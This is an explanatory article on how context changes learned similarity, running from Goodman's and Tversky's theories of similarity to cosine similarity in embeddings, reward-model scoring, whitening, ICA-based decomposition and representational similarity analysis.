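# Context-dependence of learned similarity in reward models and embedding spaces

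## What does it mean for a model to treat two things as similar?

Learned similarity is the degree to which a machine-learning model represents two inputs alike, or responds to them alike. Embedding models and reward models both depend heavily on it. An embedding model turns each input, such as a word, an image or a paragraph, into a vector of numbers, and search engines treat inputs with nearby vectors as related. A reward model reads a request and a reply and returns a single number rating the reply. Developers use these ratings to steer chatbots towards replies that people prefer. Both kinds of model learn from their training data which inputs to treat as alike.

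Two inputs can be alike in one way and different in another. For example, two answers to a medical question may both be correct while one is kind and the other curt. Whether they count as similar depends on how much correctness matters relative to kindness, and a frightened patient may weigh the two differently from a doctor checking a dose. A *feature* is any property in which inputs can differ. A *feature weight* is how much a difference in that property counts in a judgement of similarity or preference. *Context* is whatever changes the judgement while the compared items stay the same. Philosophers and psychologists debated these questions decades before anyone trained a reward model, and their arguments apply to trained models with few changes.

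### Goodman's objection and a reply

In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1970), the philosopher Nelson Goodman called similarity "a pretender, an impostor, a quack". The last of his seven complaints, which underlies several of the others, is about defining similarity by shared properties. If two things are similar whenever they share at least one property, then everything is similar to everything, because any two things have some property in common. If they must share all their properties, no two things are similar. The obvious repair is to count shared properties, so that a and b are more alike than c and d if they have more properties in common.

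Goodman showed that if a property is just a class of things, so that "red" is the class of red things, then every pair of objects shares the same number of properties. In a universe of three objects, any two belong together to exactly two classes: the class of that pair and the class of all three. In a universe of n objects, any two share 2ⁿ⁻² classes, because each of the other n − 2 objects can be either in or out of a class that contains the pair.

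Most of those classes are of no interest, such as the one whose members are the Moon, one left shoe and the city of Lyon. Goodman considered counting only the important properties, or weighting properties by importance, but objected that importance changes with the context and with the interests of whoever is comparing. His example was luggage at an airport. A bystander may notice shape, size and colour, while the pilot cares about weight and the owner about where a bag is going and whose it is, so each may consider different bags most alike.

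Nelson Goodman compared similarity to motion. Saying that two things are similar is incomplete until someone specifies in what respect, just as "it is moving" is incomplete until someone specifies a frame of reference. But he thought that specifying the respect makes the word "similar" redundant, whereas a statement about motion still needs the word "moving" after the frame is specified. For example, saying that two replies are similar in being correct just means that both are correct.

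Another complaint was that resemblance to the past cannot determine a prediction. Wherever the next data point on a graph falls, some curve passes through it and all the earlier points, so any prediction resembles the past in some way. Likewise, a model's finite training examples are compatible with countless ways of generalizing to new inputs, and similarity cannot select one until something else has settled which kinds of similarity matter.

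In *Respects for Similarity*, the psychologists Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) agreed with Goodman that similarity is flexible, "even disturbingly flexible", but denied that it is arbitrary. They argued in part that Goodman had treated "similar" as shorthand for "identical in respect P", when most judgements combine several properties. The rule for combining them also affects the judgement. If mismatches multiply, for instance, a second mismatch removes a share of the similarity left after the first, whereas under an additive rule each mismatch removes a fixed amount. A match on many properties also supports guesses about properties nobody has checked, which a match on a single property hardly does.

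The more original part of their answer was that the comparison itself determines the respects in which two things are similar. In one experiment, 24 students saw drawings in pairs and typed what the two shared and how they differed. Most sets included an ambiguous drawing. One such drawing could have three prongs or four, depending on whether the viewer took the last bump for a prong or for part of the base. Some students saw it beside a drawing that clearly had three prongs, and others saw it beside one that clearly had four. They tended to interpret it to match its neighbour. On average, descriptions that agreed with the neighbour appeared 15.75 times per set, and descriptions that conflicted with it appeared 4.86 times. Matching interpretations were more common even when students were listing differences (7.20 against 4.76).

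In a second experiment, Medin and colleagues tested whether the direction of a comparison matters. They had 36 students compare pairs of words and list common features, with half of the students getting each pair in reverse order. More students mentioned farms when asked how similar dogs are to cows than when asked how similar cows are to dogs. Students leaned slightly towards features of the second term, listing 368 of them against 312 for the first term, among the features that two judges classified the same way. The instructions had also told students to think about the second term first, but follow-up work without that instruction found the same lean, so the instruction probably doesn't fully explain it.

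These results show that the respects in which things are compared vary in an orderly way, so someone who knows the context can often predict them. I don't think the results refute Goodman, who could accept all of them.

 

In a trained model, the respects in which two inputs are similar are numbers that we can inspect. But most embedding models compute each input's vector separately, before any comparison. Changing the feature weights afterwards can make prongs count for more or less, but it can't turn a three-pronged figure into a four-pronged one because of the figure beside it, which is roughly what the students did.

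### Tversky's contrast model

Much of the psychological side of this debate goes back to Amos Tversky's *Features of Similarity* (1977). Most earlier theories represented objects as points in a space and treated the distance between them as their dissimilarity. Tversky questioned whether judgements of similarity obey the rules that any distance must obey. One rule is symmetry, which means that the distance from a to b equals the distance from b to a. Another is the triangle inequality, which means that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. Tversky cast doubt on the triangle inequality with an example adapted from William James. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close together on the map, and Cuba was similar to Russia in its politics, yet Jamaica and Russia were not similar at all.

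In place of points Tversky gave each object a set of features. If A is the feature set of a, and B that of b, his contrast model is

s(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

Here A ∩ B is the set of features that both objects have, A − B is the set that only a has, and B − A is the set that only b has. The function f measures how salient a set of features is. The nonnegative constants θ, α and β set how much the shared features raise similarity and how much the features unique to a and to b, respectively, lower it.

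Asymmetry follows from a line of algebra. Subtracting the similarity of b to a from that of a to b leaves

s(a, b) − s(b, a) = (α − β) [f(B − A) − f(A − B)]

The difference vanishes if α = β, or if the two objects are equally salient. Tversky expected α to exceed β in a question such as "how similar is a to b?", because people focus on the subject of the comparison. People should then judge a less prominent object to be more similar to a prominent one than the reverse. In his study, 66 of 69 students preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to its reverse. Two further groups of 77 students rated the similarity of 21 pairs of countries in opposite orders, and the ratings were higher when the more prominent country came second.

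People also gave more weight to shared features when judging similarity and to distinctive features when judging difference. Asked which pair of countries was more similar, 67% of one group of students chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal. Asked which pair was more *different*, 70% of another group also chose the two Germanies. The students knew more about the Germanies, so they had more features of both kinds to consider for that pair.

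### Austria and its neighbours

In Tversky's model, context changes the weights that f assigns to features. For example, a person judging the political similarity of two countries gives nonpolitical features zero weight. Tversky also argued that the weights depend on the set of objects being compared, even when no criterion is stated. He proposed that a feature gains weight when it helps sort the set into groups, which he called the diagnosticity hypothesis.

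In his best-known test, Amos Tversky asked students which of three countries was most similar to Austria. Sweden and Hungary were always among the choices, and the third country varied.

| Third country | Chose Sweden | Chose Hungary | Chose the third country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

Replacing Poland with Norway made Hungary the most common choice for the country most similar to Austria. Medin and colleagues attribute the change to how each set naturally divides. In the 1970s, the set with Poland split into communist and non-communist countries, which put Austria with Sweden. The set with Norway split by geography, which put Austria with Hungary. The shift was unusually large for Austria; across all 20 pairs of sets, it averaged 9 percentage points.

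Medin and colleagues also raised a more mundane explanation. Norway may have taken votes from Sweden without changing how similar anyone thought Sweden and Austria were. We can check this roughly from the published shares. If we add Norway's votes to Sweden's, and Poland's to Hungary's, the split between the Nordic and eastern countries moves only from 49–51 to 40–60, a difference of about three people in a group of 35 students.

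Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, tested this by repeating the country experiment with 198 Dutch students and 201 online workers, then having the same people rank all three options. Vote-splitting cannot affect whether someone ranks Sweden above Hungary. The original pattern appeared in the choices, at 7.8 and 4.4 points on average, but not in the rankings (−1.2 and 1.2 points, neither distinguishable from zero).

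Tversky had run a similar test with schematic faces, with less clear results. Students chose a frowning face as most similar to a neutral one 44% of the time when the extra option was a smiling face, and 12% of the time when it was another frowning face. Even when the two frowning faces are pooled, the share drops from 44% to 20%, which is more than vote-splitting alone can explain. When Evers and Lakens repeated the test, an effect of 17.5 points remained in the rankings of online workers, but Dutch students showed no significant effect. Across all four of their studies combined, they found no reliable effect after removing vote-splitting (standardised difference 0.09, 95% interval −0.07 to 0.25).

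The Austria result illustrates how a comparison set *could* change similarity, but it is weak evidence that it does. Ratings are better evidence because the options don't compete for votes. Tversky found that people rated neighbouring countries as more similar when the list mixed European pairs with American ones than when every pair came from one continent, presumably because being European doesn't distinguish any of the countries in an all-European list. The effect was only modestly significant. Medin and colleagues asked 63 students to rate the similarity of word pairs from 1 to 9. When the pairs were shown separately, sunrise and sunset scored 4.6, while sunrise and sunbeam scored 5.2. When they were shown together, the order reversed, with sunrise and sunset at 6.4 and sunrise and sunbeam at 5.7. Only two of the eight sets built around opposites reversed fully, but showing pairs together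 generally raised the ratings of opposites more than those of the other pairs.

### A distance with adjustable weights

Tversky's results did not finish off the geometric approach. The psychologist Robert Nosofsky kept the points and let context change how much each dimension counts. In a simple form, the squared distance between a and b is

d²(a, b) = w₁(a₁ − b₁)² + w₂(a₂ − b₂)² + … + wₖ(aₖ − bₖ)²

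where a₁ is the position of a on the first dimension and w₁ is that dimension's weight. Similarity then falls off as distance grows, usually exponentially. The positions stay where they are, and attention changes only the weights.

Nosofsky applied this to 16 simple stimuli in *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*. He first recovered the stimuli's positions from the errors people made when identifying them one by one, then used the same positions to predict how people would sort them in four categorisation tasks. The predictions were accurate, and their accuracy depended on assuming that attention changes similarities from one task to the next. Nosofsky and Johansen add a second adjustable quantity, sensitivity, which controls how quickly similarity drops with distance. Changing sensitivity can make all the items more or less similar,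 but changing which of two items is nearer requires changing the attention weights.

A small example shows how. Score three replies to the same question on correctness, warmth and brevity, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- A = (1, 1, 0), correct and warm but long
- B = (1, 0, 1), correct and brief but cold
- C = (0, 1, 0), warm and long but wrong

| Weights (correctness, warmth, brevity) | Squared distance A–B | Squared distance A–C | Nearest to A |
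|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | C |
| (3, 0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 3 | B |

With equal weights, the correct, warm reply (A) is closer to the wrong reply (C) than to the other correct one (B). A and C differ only in correctness, so their squared distance is w₁, while A and B differ in warmth and brevity, so theirs is w₂ + w₃. A's nearest neighbour therefore changes from C to B when w₁ exceeds w₂ + w₃, even though the replies themselves stay the same.

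Unlike the contrast model, a weighted distance must be symmetric for any fixed set of weights. It can therefore reproduce the North Korea result only if "how similar is a to b?" and "how similar is b to a?" count as different contexts with different weights. That may well be right, but it is an extra assumption.

### Embeddings and reward models

In the example, somebody chose the three features and wrote down the scores, but a trained model learns its own features during training. An *embedding* is the vector of numbers a model uses to represent an input. It often has hundreds or thousands of entries, and an entry rarely corresponds to a single feature such as warmth. A feature may instead lie along a direction that mixes many entries, or the model may not represent it at all. The feature weights are then implicit in the distances between embeddings. If training has moved correct and incorrect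 replies far apart and left warm and cold ones close together, correctness has a large weight, whether or not anyone intended it.

The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings u and v is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator multiplies matching entries and adds up the products, and the denominator multiplies the lengths of the two vectors. The result runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. As with distance, changing the weights changes which reply is more similar to A. With equal weights, cosine similarity is 0.50 for A and B and 0.71 for A and C. Stretching each axis by the square root of its weight, with the weights (3, 0.5, 0.5), gives 0.86 and 0.38. This matters because some training methods don't determine how much each axis is stretched, which makes the cosine values partly arbitrary.

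Reward models learn from *preference pairs*. A preference pair is a prompt x with two responses, one of which a person or another model has labelled as preferred. A typical *reward model* is a language model with its last step replaced. It reads the prompt and one response y and produces a hidden state h(x, y), which is an embedding of the two together. A final weight vector w, the *scalar head*, turns that hidden state into a score:

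r(x, y) = w · h(x, y)

To learn from labels the model needs a link between scores and choices. The standard link is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. It gives the probability that response y₁ beats response y₂ as

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

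where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. The score of the preferred response minus that of the other is the *margin*, and training minimises −log σ(margin), averaged over the preference pairs. Only differences count. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt changes no probability, so a raw score means little on its own.

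Since the scalar head is linear, the margin equals w · [h(x, y₁) − h(x, y₂)], where y₁ is the preferred response and the bracketed term is the *difference vector*. Anything the two responses have in common cancels out of this vector. If the hidden state for each of the three earlier replies were just its three scores, a preference for A over B would give the difference vector (0, 1, −1). A and B are both correct, so the label carries no direct information about correctness. Its effect on the rewards for other replies depends on the extent to which the model treats them as similar to those two.

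A reward model can therefore treat two replies as alike because the distance between them is small or because their scores are close, and these two measures can disagree. With a head of (1, 1, 1), A and B both score 2 and C scores 1, but A's nearest neighbour is C. The two measures also use weights differently. Unlike a distance, a score depends on which reply has more of a feature, and a head can put a negative weight on a feature such as length.

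Changing the weights in the head can also change which response the model prefers. With weights (1, 2, 0.5), warmth counts for more than brevity, A leads B by 1.5, and the model gives A an 82% chance of winning. With (1, 0.5, 2), A trails by 1.5 and its chance falls to 18%. A switch like this is called a *preference reversal* when a change of context causes it. But an ordinary reward model has only one head, which is fixed in training and used for every prompt. Warmth can therefore count for more under one prompt than under another only if the hidden states of warm and cold replies are further apart along w under the first prompt. The formula doesn't guarantee this, and whether it happens reliably is an empirical question.

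### Four kinds of context

"Context" has so far covered several different things, and they enter a model at different points.

The *comparison set* is the collection of other items under consideration, such as Norway or Poland in the Austria experiment. An embedding model that encodes items one at a time has no access to this set, so its vectors for Austria and Sweden are the same whatever else is on the list. Any effect of the set has to come from a later step that processes the items together. The same is true of a reward model that scores each response alone.

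A *stated criterion* can specify the respect in which to compare two things, as when someone asks how similar a pear and an apple are in taste, or it can specify a purpose and leave the judge to choose the respects. Medin and colleagues cite work by Lawrence Barsalou in which people found a snake and a raccoon much more similar when given the context of pets. Goodman's objection calls for this kind of context, which is also the easiest kind to control in an experiment.

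With a reward model, the *prompt* is the request that the responses answer. "Explain this to my frightened daughter" and "one line, please" call for different qualities without naming warmth or brevity as a criterion, so a good judge has to infer how much each quality should count. With language models, the distinction between a request and a criterion can blur because an experimenter may write a criterion into the prompt. The distinction is still useful, because a model that follows "judge only on correctness" has shown that it can obey an instruction, but not that it can infer from a request that correctness is what matters.

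The *data source* is the people or models that compared the items to produce the training labels, and the guidelines they followed. Goodman's pilot and passenger would label the same luggage differently. Medin and colleagues describe a more systematic case, from research by Chi, Feltovich and Glaser, in which novices grouped physics problems by surface features and experts by the underlying principle. A model trained on the novices' groupings would learn different feature weights from one trained on the experts' groupings of the same problems. The data source also acts earlier than the other kinds of context, because it shapes the weights during training, and an ordinary model has no setting that would switch it from the novices' view to the experts' afterwards. If a dataset combines both groups' labels without recording who gave which, the model can't tell the two views apart and will tend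 to learn a compromise that may match neither.

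## Does cosine similarity between embeddings measure anything fixed?

Cosine similarity implicitly weights features by how far the embeddings spread along each direction, so it measures something fixed only if training fixes those spreads.

### Rescaling without changing a prediction

Cosine similarity between embeddings does not always measure something fixed, as an example from recommender systems shows. A film service can predict how much a user will like a film by taking the dot product of a user vector and a film vector. Suppose two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a user has the vector (3, 1). The predicted scores are 4 and 2, and the cosine similarity between the films is 0. If the service doubles the first coordinate of every film vector and halves the first coordinate of every user vector, the predicted scores stay the same, but the cosine similarity between the two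 films rises to 0.6.

| Change to the films | Film vectors | User vector | Predicted scores | Cosine between the films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | (3, 1) | 4 and 2 | 0 |
| Double the first coordinate | (2, 1) and (2, −1) | (1.5, 1) | 4 and 2 | 0.6 |
| Double the second coordinate | (1, 2) and (1, −2) | (3, 0.5) | 4 and 2 | −0.6 |

The two films go from unrelated to fairly similar to fairly opposed, while every prediction for every user stays the same.

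Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, asked which training objectives permit this. Their data is a matrix X with a row for each user and a column for each item. The model learns two matrices, A and B, each with one row per item and k columns, and approximates X by XABᵀ. The rows of B are the item embeddings, and the rows of XA are the user embeddings. Training minimises the error plus a penalty on large numbers, known as regularisation, which discourages the model from fitting noise. Two versions of the penalty are common:

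(1) ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

(2) ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

In objective (1), A and B appear only through their product. Let D be a diagonal matrix holding one stretch factor for each dimension, and replace A with AD and B with BD⁻¹. Then

(AD)(BD⁻¹)ᵀ = A D D⁻¹ Bᵀ = ABᵀ

so the error and the penalty are both unchanged. Every D gives an equally good solution, yet the cosines between items depend on D. In an extreme case, where the model has as many dimensions as there are items, one permitted D makes all the item embeddings perpendicular, so that each item is similar only to itself. Another gives users the same cosines as their rows in the raw data, as if the model had learned nothing about them.

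Objective (2) penalises the user and item embeddings separately, which removes the freedom to rescale each dimension. Along one dimension, let P be the sum of the squared user entries and Q the sum of the squared item entries. Multiplying the item entries by c and dividing the user entries by c changes the penalty from P + Q to P/c² + c²Q, which is smallest when the two terms are equal. Only one scale achieves this, so the cosines are unique. Rotations of the whole space are still possible, but they don't affect cosine.

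The regularisation then sets the feature weights. A singular value decomposition splits X into separate patterns, each with a strength σ. Under objective (2), the dot product of two items weights each pattern by σ − λ, or by zero if λ is larger than σ. Suppose X has two patterns, with strengths 10 and 4, and two items agree on the first and are opposite on the second, like the films above. Their cosine is (w₁ − w₂)/(w₁ + w₂), where w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the two patterns. It equals 0.5 when λ is 1, 0.75 when λ is 3, and 1 when λ is 5, because the second pattern then has zero weight.

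Unlike D, λ affects the predictions. Developers usually tune λ to make the predictions accurate, and the similarities are a by-product of that tuning. Steck and colleagues leave open whether the unique weights are good. They also note that objective (1) has tended to predict new data better, so avoiding it may make predictions less accurate.

They illustrated the problem with simulated data on 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters. Three choices of D under objective (1), and the single solution under objective (2), produced four visibly different maps of which items were alike. They chose the values of D themselves and compared the maps by eye, so the simulation doesn't show how often ordinary training gives misleading cosines. Their proof covers only linear models, though they conjecture that deep networks have the same problem or a worse one.

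### Training on normalised embeddings

Bouhsine (*In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, 2026) accepts the algebra but blames the training objective. A dot-product objective is unaffected by rescaling that changes cosine similarity, so the two are mismatched. The remedy is to give every embedding a length of 1 during training. Doing so afterwards doesn't change the cosine similarities, because cosine already divides by the lengths.

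Bouhsine claims to prove that any rescaling other than D = I, which changes nothing, would change the length of at least one unit-length embedding. The proof has a gap, because stretching along one axis can offset shrinking along another. Scaled to length 1, the two films are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. A rescaling can turn them into (2, 1)/√5 and (2, −1)/√5, which also have length 1, yet their cosine rises from 0 to 0.6.

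Each item's length gives one linear equation in the squared stretch factors, so k items with sufficiently varied embeddings rule out every rescaling in k dimensions. Real models have a few hundred dimensions and far more items than dimensions.

A simpler argument applies to many text encoders. If one encoder embeds both texts in a pair and the training loss depends on their cosine, that cosine is the model's prediction, so it can't change without changing the predictions. This argument doesn't cover comparing two images with a model such as CLIP, which trains on cosines between images and captions. That case relies on the counting argument.

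The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since the first remedy Steck and colleagues list is to train for cosine similarity. But Bouhsine also says that the scores of sentence encoders trained this way "reflect genuine semantic relationships", which doesn't follow. Training for cosine fixes the feature weights at values that depend on the training pairs and the loss, and some of those weights may be ones nobody wanted.

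*Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) tests how cosine similarity changes with text length. Liu and Shu cut each of 20,000 Reddit comments to between 10 and 150 words and measured the average cosine between comments at each length. They used two encoders trained for sentence similarity, BGE and mpnet, and one language model without that training, DeBERTa-v3, whose hidden states they averaged over each comment. The random pairs in the table come from their wider sample of comments.

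| Encoder | Trained for similarity? | Mean cosine of random pairs | Mean cosine as length rises from 10 to 150 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | No | 0.924 | Rises from 0.904 to 0.968 |
| BGE | Yes | 0.520 | Rises from 0.452 to 0.612 |
| mpnet | Yes | 0.111 | Stays between 0.125 and 0.151 |

The comments and topics were the same at every length, but length still has a large effect in BGE, which its developers trained for similarity. Length has very little effect in mpnet, so a model can avoid the problem, but training for cosine doesn't guarantee that it will. The table also shows why a cosine means little without a baseline, since 0.5 is ordinary for two random comments in BGE but would be high in mpnet.

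Such weights can produce false findings. Using DeBERTa, Liu had earlier reported that conservative Reddit users began writing more alike after ChatGPT appeared, while liberal users changed much less. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, 81% of the difference between the groups remained. Conservative users' comments had been getting shorter until 2022, and Liu had mistaken the end of that trend for a change in content.

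### Hidden states that nobody trained for cosine

People often compute cosines between the hidden states of networks trained for something else, such as predicting the next word or classifying images. Here the freedom is wider than stretching axes. Suppose one layer produces a hidden state h and the next multiplies it by a matrix W. For any invertible matrix M, replacing h with Mh and W with WM⁻¹ leaves the output at Wh. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, writes the cosine after such a change as

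uᵀGv / (√(uᵀGu) √(vᵀGv)), where G = MᵀM

The matrix G contains feature weights. Its diagonal entries act like the weights in a weighted distance, while its off-diagonal entries weight the product of one coordinate of u and a different coordinate of v. If M is a rotation, G is the identity matrix and the cosine stays the same.

Cain inserted transformations of this kind into two small trained networks. In the first, which recognised handwritten digits, the cosine between two hidden states changed by 0.13 on average, although every predicted digit stayed the same. The average overlap between an image's ten nearest neighbours before and after was 0.72. Cain reads this as 28% of neighbours changing, but the overlap is divided by the number of distinct images in the two lists, so the figure is closer to 16%. In the second, an image classifier, a transformation that stretched one direction 20 times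 as much as another changed the nearest neighbour of 37% of images.

These experiments show that networks with identical predictions can differ in which inputs they represent as similar. They don't show that ordinary training produces such differences, since Cain chose the transformations and tested one layer at a time.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) had already made a similar point about the last step of a language model. The model gives a word y a probability proportional to exp(h(x) · g(y)), where h(x) is the embedding of the text so far and g(y) is a vector for the word. Applying an invertible matrix M to every g and the transposed inverse of M to every h leaves every probability unchanged. A reward model's embeddings can be transformed in the same way without changing its score, if the compensating matrix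 is applied to its scalar head.

Training on probabilities therefore doesn't single out any measure of angle, and Park and colleagues proposed a principle for choosing one. Their *causal inner product* makes two concepts perpendicular if either can vary without the other. For example, a word can be English or French and male or female in any combination, so language and gender should be perpendicular.

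Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that how much vectors can be changed without affecting the model's output also depends on where in the network they come from. An attention layer takes dot products between "query" and "key" vectors, so stretching all the queries along one direction and shrinking all the keys along it by the same factor leaves the output unchanged. This can change the cosine between two queries, so that cosine is not a property of what the model computes. The same change has no effect on the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to, so it gives no reason to distrust cosines there.

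Training can favour some of these equivalent solutions over others. Many developers use weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that acts much like objective (2), so the solutions no longer have exactly equal loss. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) cites work suggesting that gradient descent often produces a space in which ordinary angles are meaningful, and that in Llama models cosine behaves much like the causal inner product. Cosines between hidden states can therefore be useful, but their usefulness has to be checked for each model.

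### When a few coordinates swamp the rest

The cosine similarity between unrelated inputs is worth checking because it can differ between models. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports an average cosine between the last hidden states of different prompts of about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral models, but about 0.8 in a Pythia model.

A single large coordinate that all inputs share can produce a high average cosine similarity. The vectors (C, 1, 0) and (C, 0, 1) share only C, and their cosine is C²/(C² + 1), which is 0 when C is 0, 0.9 when C is 3, and 0.99 when C is 10. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) uses the same reasoning to explain why certain outlier vectors in image models are similar across unrelated images.

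Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, studied GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, four early language models with 768 dimensions each. A cosine is a sum with one term per dimension, so they could calculate how much each dimension contributed to the average cosine between random words. One to three dimensions often contributed most of it. In XLNet's final layer, one coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged close to 0 with a standard deviation of 0.77. That coordinate therefore adds about 32,400 to a vector's squared length, and the other 767 together add about 460. If those 767 coordinates were independent between words, two unrelated words would have a cosine of almost 0.99.

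The dominant coordinates in these models were large and often varied a great deal from word to word, so they could affect which pairs scored higher than others. A large coordinate that barely varied would only raise all the cosines. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed one dimension from XLNet's final layer, the new cosines explained only 2.8% of the variance in the old ones. For GPT-2's final layer, the figure was 82% after removing one dimension and 23% after removing three. For the older word vectors Word2vec and GloVe, it was about 99% after removing one.

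The coordinates that contributed most to cosine similarity responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in a text, which most people don't have in mind when they ask whether two words are similar. In GPT-2 and XLNet, setting these coordinates to zero hardly changed the predicted words.

This doesn't fully hold for newer models. *Embracing Anisotropy* (2026) reports that masking a very small number of hidden dimensions sharply reduced a language model's accuracy on algebra questions, while masking most of the others made little difference. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes coordinates hundreds or thousands of times the typical size in every model examined so far, and cites evidence that removing them can make a model worse. Researchers therefore have to measure a coordinate's share of the cosine and its effect on the output separately.

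These huge values also tend to occur at a single token position, so their effect on cosine depends on which vectors are compared. They reach about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, according to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. If one token in a 100-token text had a value of 8,000 in some coordinate, averaging the hidden states would still leave 80 in that coordinate. Comparing only tokens after that one would avoid the problem.

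### Fixing the weights on purpose

The simplest repair is to standardise the embeddings by subtracting each coordinate's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Of the repairs Timkey and van Schijndel tried, this brought cosines closest to people's ratings of word similarity. It also cancels any stretching of the axes, including the D that objective (1) leaves free, but not transformations that mix the axes.

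*Whitening* does. It rescales the space so that every direction has the same variance and no two coordinates are correlated. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings, the dot product of u and v after whitening is uᵀΣ⁻¹v. Transforming the space by M turns Σ into MΣMᵀ, and then

(Mu)ᵀ(MΣMᵀ)⁻¹(Mv) = uᵀΣ⁻¹v

so the cosine after whitening is the same for every M. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) computes the causal inner product in the same way, using the covariance of a language model's word vectors.

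Whitening does give a fixed quantity, but only relative to the inputs used to estimate Σ. A covariance estimated from medical answers would give different feature weights from one estimated from recipes, so the similarity still depends on a comparison set. But whitening gives less weight to features that vary a lot, which is roughly the opposite of what Tversky's diagnosticity hypothesis predicts.

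Whitening is also questionable because it gives every direction equal variance, even any that are mostly noise. In Cain's digit network, the variances ranged from 0.015 to 36.6, so whitening raises the weight of the weakest direction about 2,400-fold relative to the strongest. Even subtracting the average can mislead. Liu and Shu reanalysed a well-known experiment on AI-assisted story writing and found that centring the embeddings, then scaling them back to length 1, could reverse a real effect.

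### Splitting a cosine into features

A whitened cosine is still a single number, so it doesn't answer Goodman's question of in what respect two things are similar. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024) answer it in *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* with independent component analysis, which looks for axes whose values are as statistically independent as possible. They centre and whiten the embeddings, rotate them onto those axes, and scale each vector to length 1. The cosine is then the sum of the products of the two vectors' coordinates on each axis, and people can often name an axis by looking at the words that score highest on it.

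The GloVe vectors of *ultraviolet* and *light* have a cosine similarity of 0.485, which is the sum of the contributions from each axis. The two words score 0.535 and 0.554 on an axis that Yamagiwa and colleagues call "spectrum", and the product of these scores, 0.296, is the largest contribution. The next largest, from "chemistry", is 0.030. The similarity between *ultraviolet* and *spacecraft* comes mostly from a different axis, "space", which contributes 0.155 of the total of 0.260.

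Rotating the axes changes how the cosine similarity is divided among them, but not the total. Along the axes of ordinary principal component analysis, *ultraviolet* and *light* still have a similarity of 0.485, but it is spread over many small contributions that are hard to name. The reason to prefer independent axes is therefore that they are easier to interpret. When Yamagiwa and colleagues tested whether the top words on an axis belonged together, the independent axes did better. More than 100 of them also had recognisable counterparts across GloVe and four language models, which would be surprising if the axes were accidents of one model's coordinates.

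Someone can change a feature's weight directly when the axes are named. When Yamagiwa and colleagues removed the "female" component from *woman*, the result was more similar to *man* and *boy*. But each axis's contribution to similarity describes the whitened vectors, not the ones GloVe originally produced, and people name the axes by reading lists of words. *Light* scores highly on an axis called "boxing", presumably because of weight classes such as light heavyweight. That axis therefore adds a small amount, 0.014, to the similarity between *light* and *ultraviolet*, which hardly anyone comparing the two words would have intended.

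## How can a change in similarity between contexts be measured?

A rise in one cosine cannot show that a context changed anything, because similarity may have risen across all pairs. Researchers therefore usually compare whole *similarity matrices*, which are tables of the similarities between every pair in a set of items. A matrix for n items holds n(n − 1)/2 different pairs, so a hundred items give 4,950.

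### Correlating two similarity matrices

The most common method is representational similarity analysis (RSA), which *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) credits to a 2008 paper by Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini. A researcher computes the similarity of every pair of items in each context, then correlates the two lists of similarities. The embeddings can have different numbers of dimensions, because only the lists have to match in length. *Probing the contents of semantic representations from text, behavior, and brain data* (2024) uses this method to compare very different representations of the same words, with cosines as the similarities and a Spearman correlation between the lists.

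Spearman's correlation uses only ranks. If d is the difference between a pair's two ranks and m is the number of pairs, then, without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (m(m² − 1))

It is 1 when the order stays the same and −1 when the order reverses completely.

In this invented example, a model compares four replies to one question. A and B are both of medium length, but A is warm and B is cold. C is short and D is long, and both are neutral in tone. The model ranks the six pairs by similarity in length, ranks them by length again under a reworded instruction, and then ranks them by similarity in tone. Rank 1 is the most similar pair.

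| Pair | Length | Length, reworded | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| A–C | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| B–D | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B–C | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A–D | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| C–D | 6 | 5 | 1 |

Rewording the instruction moves four pairs by one place each, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 0.89. Changing the criterion to tone moves two pairs by five places each, so Σd² is 50 and ρ is −0.43.

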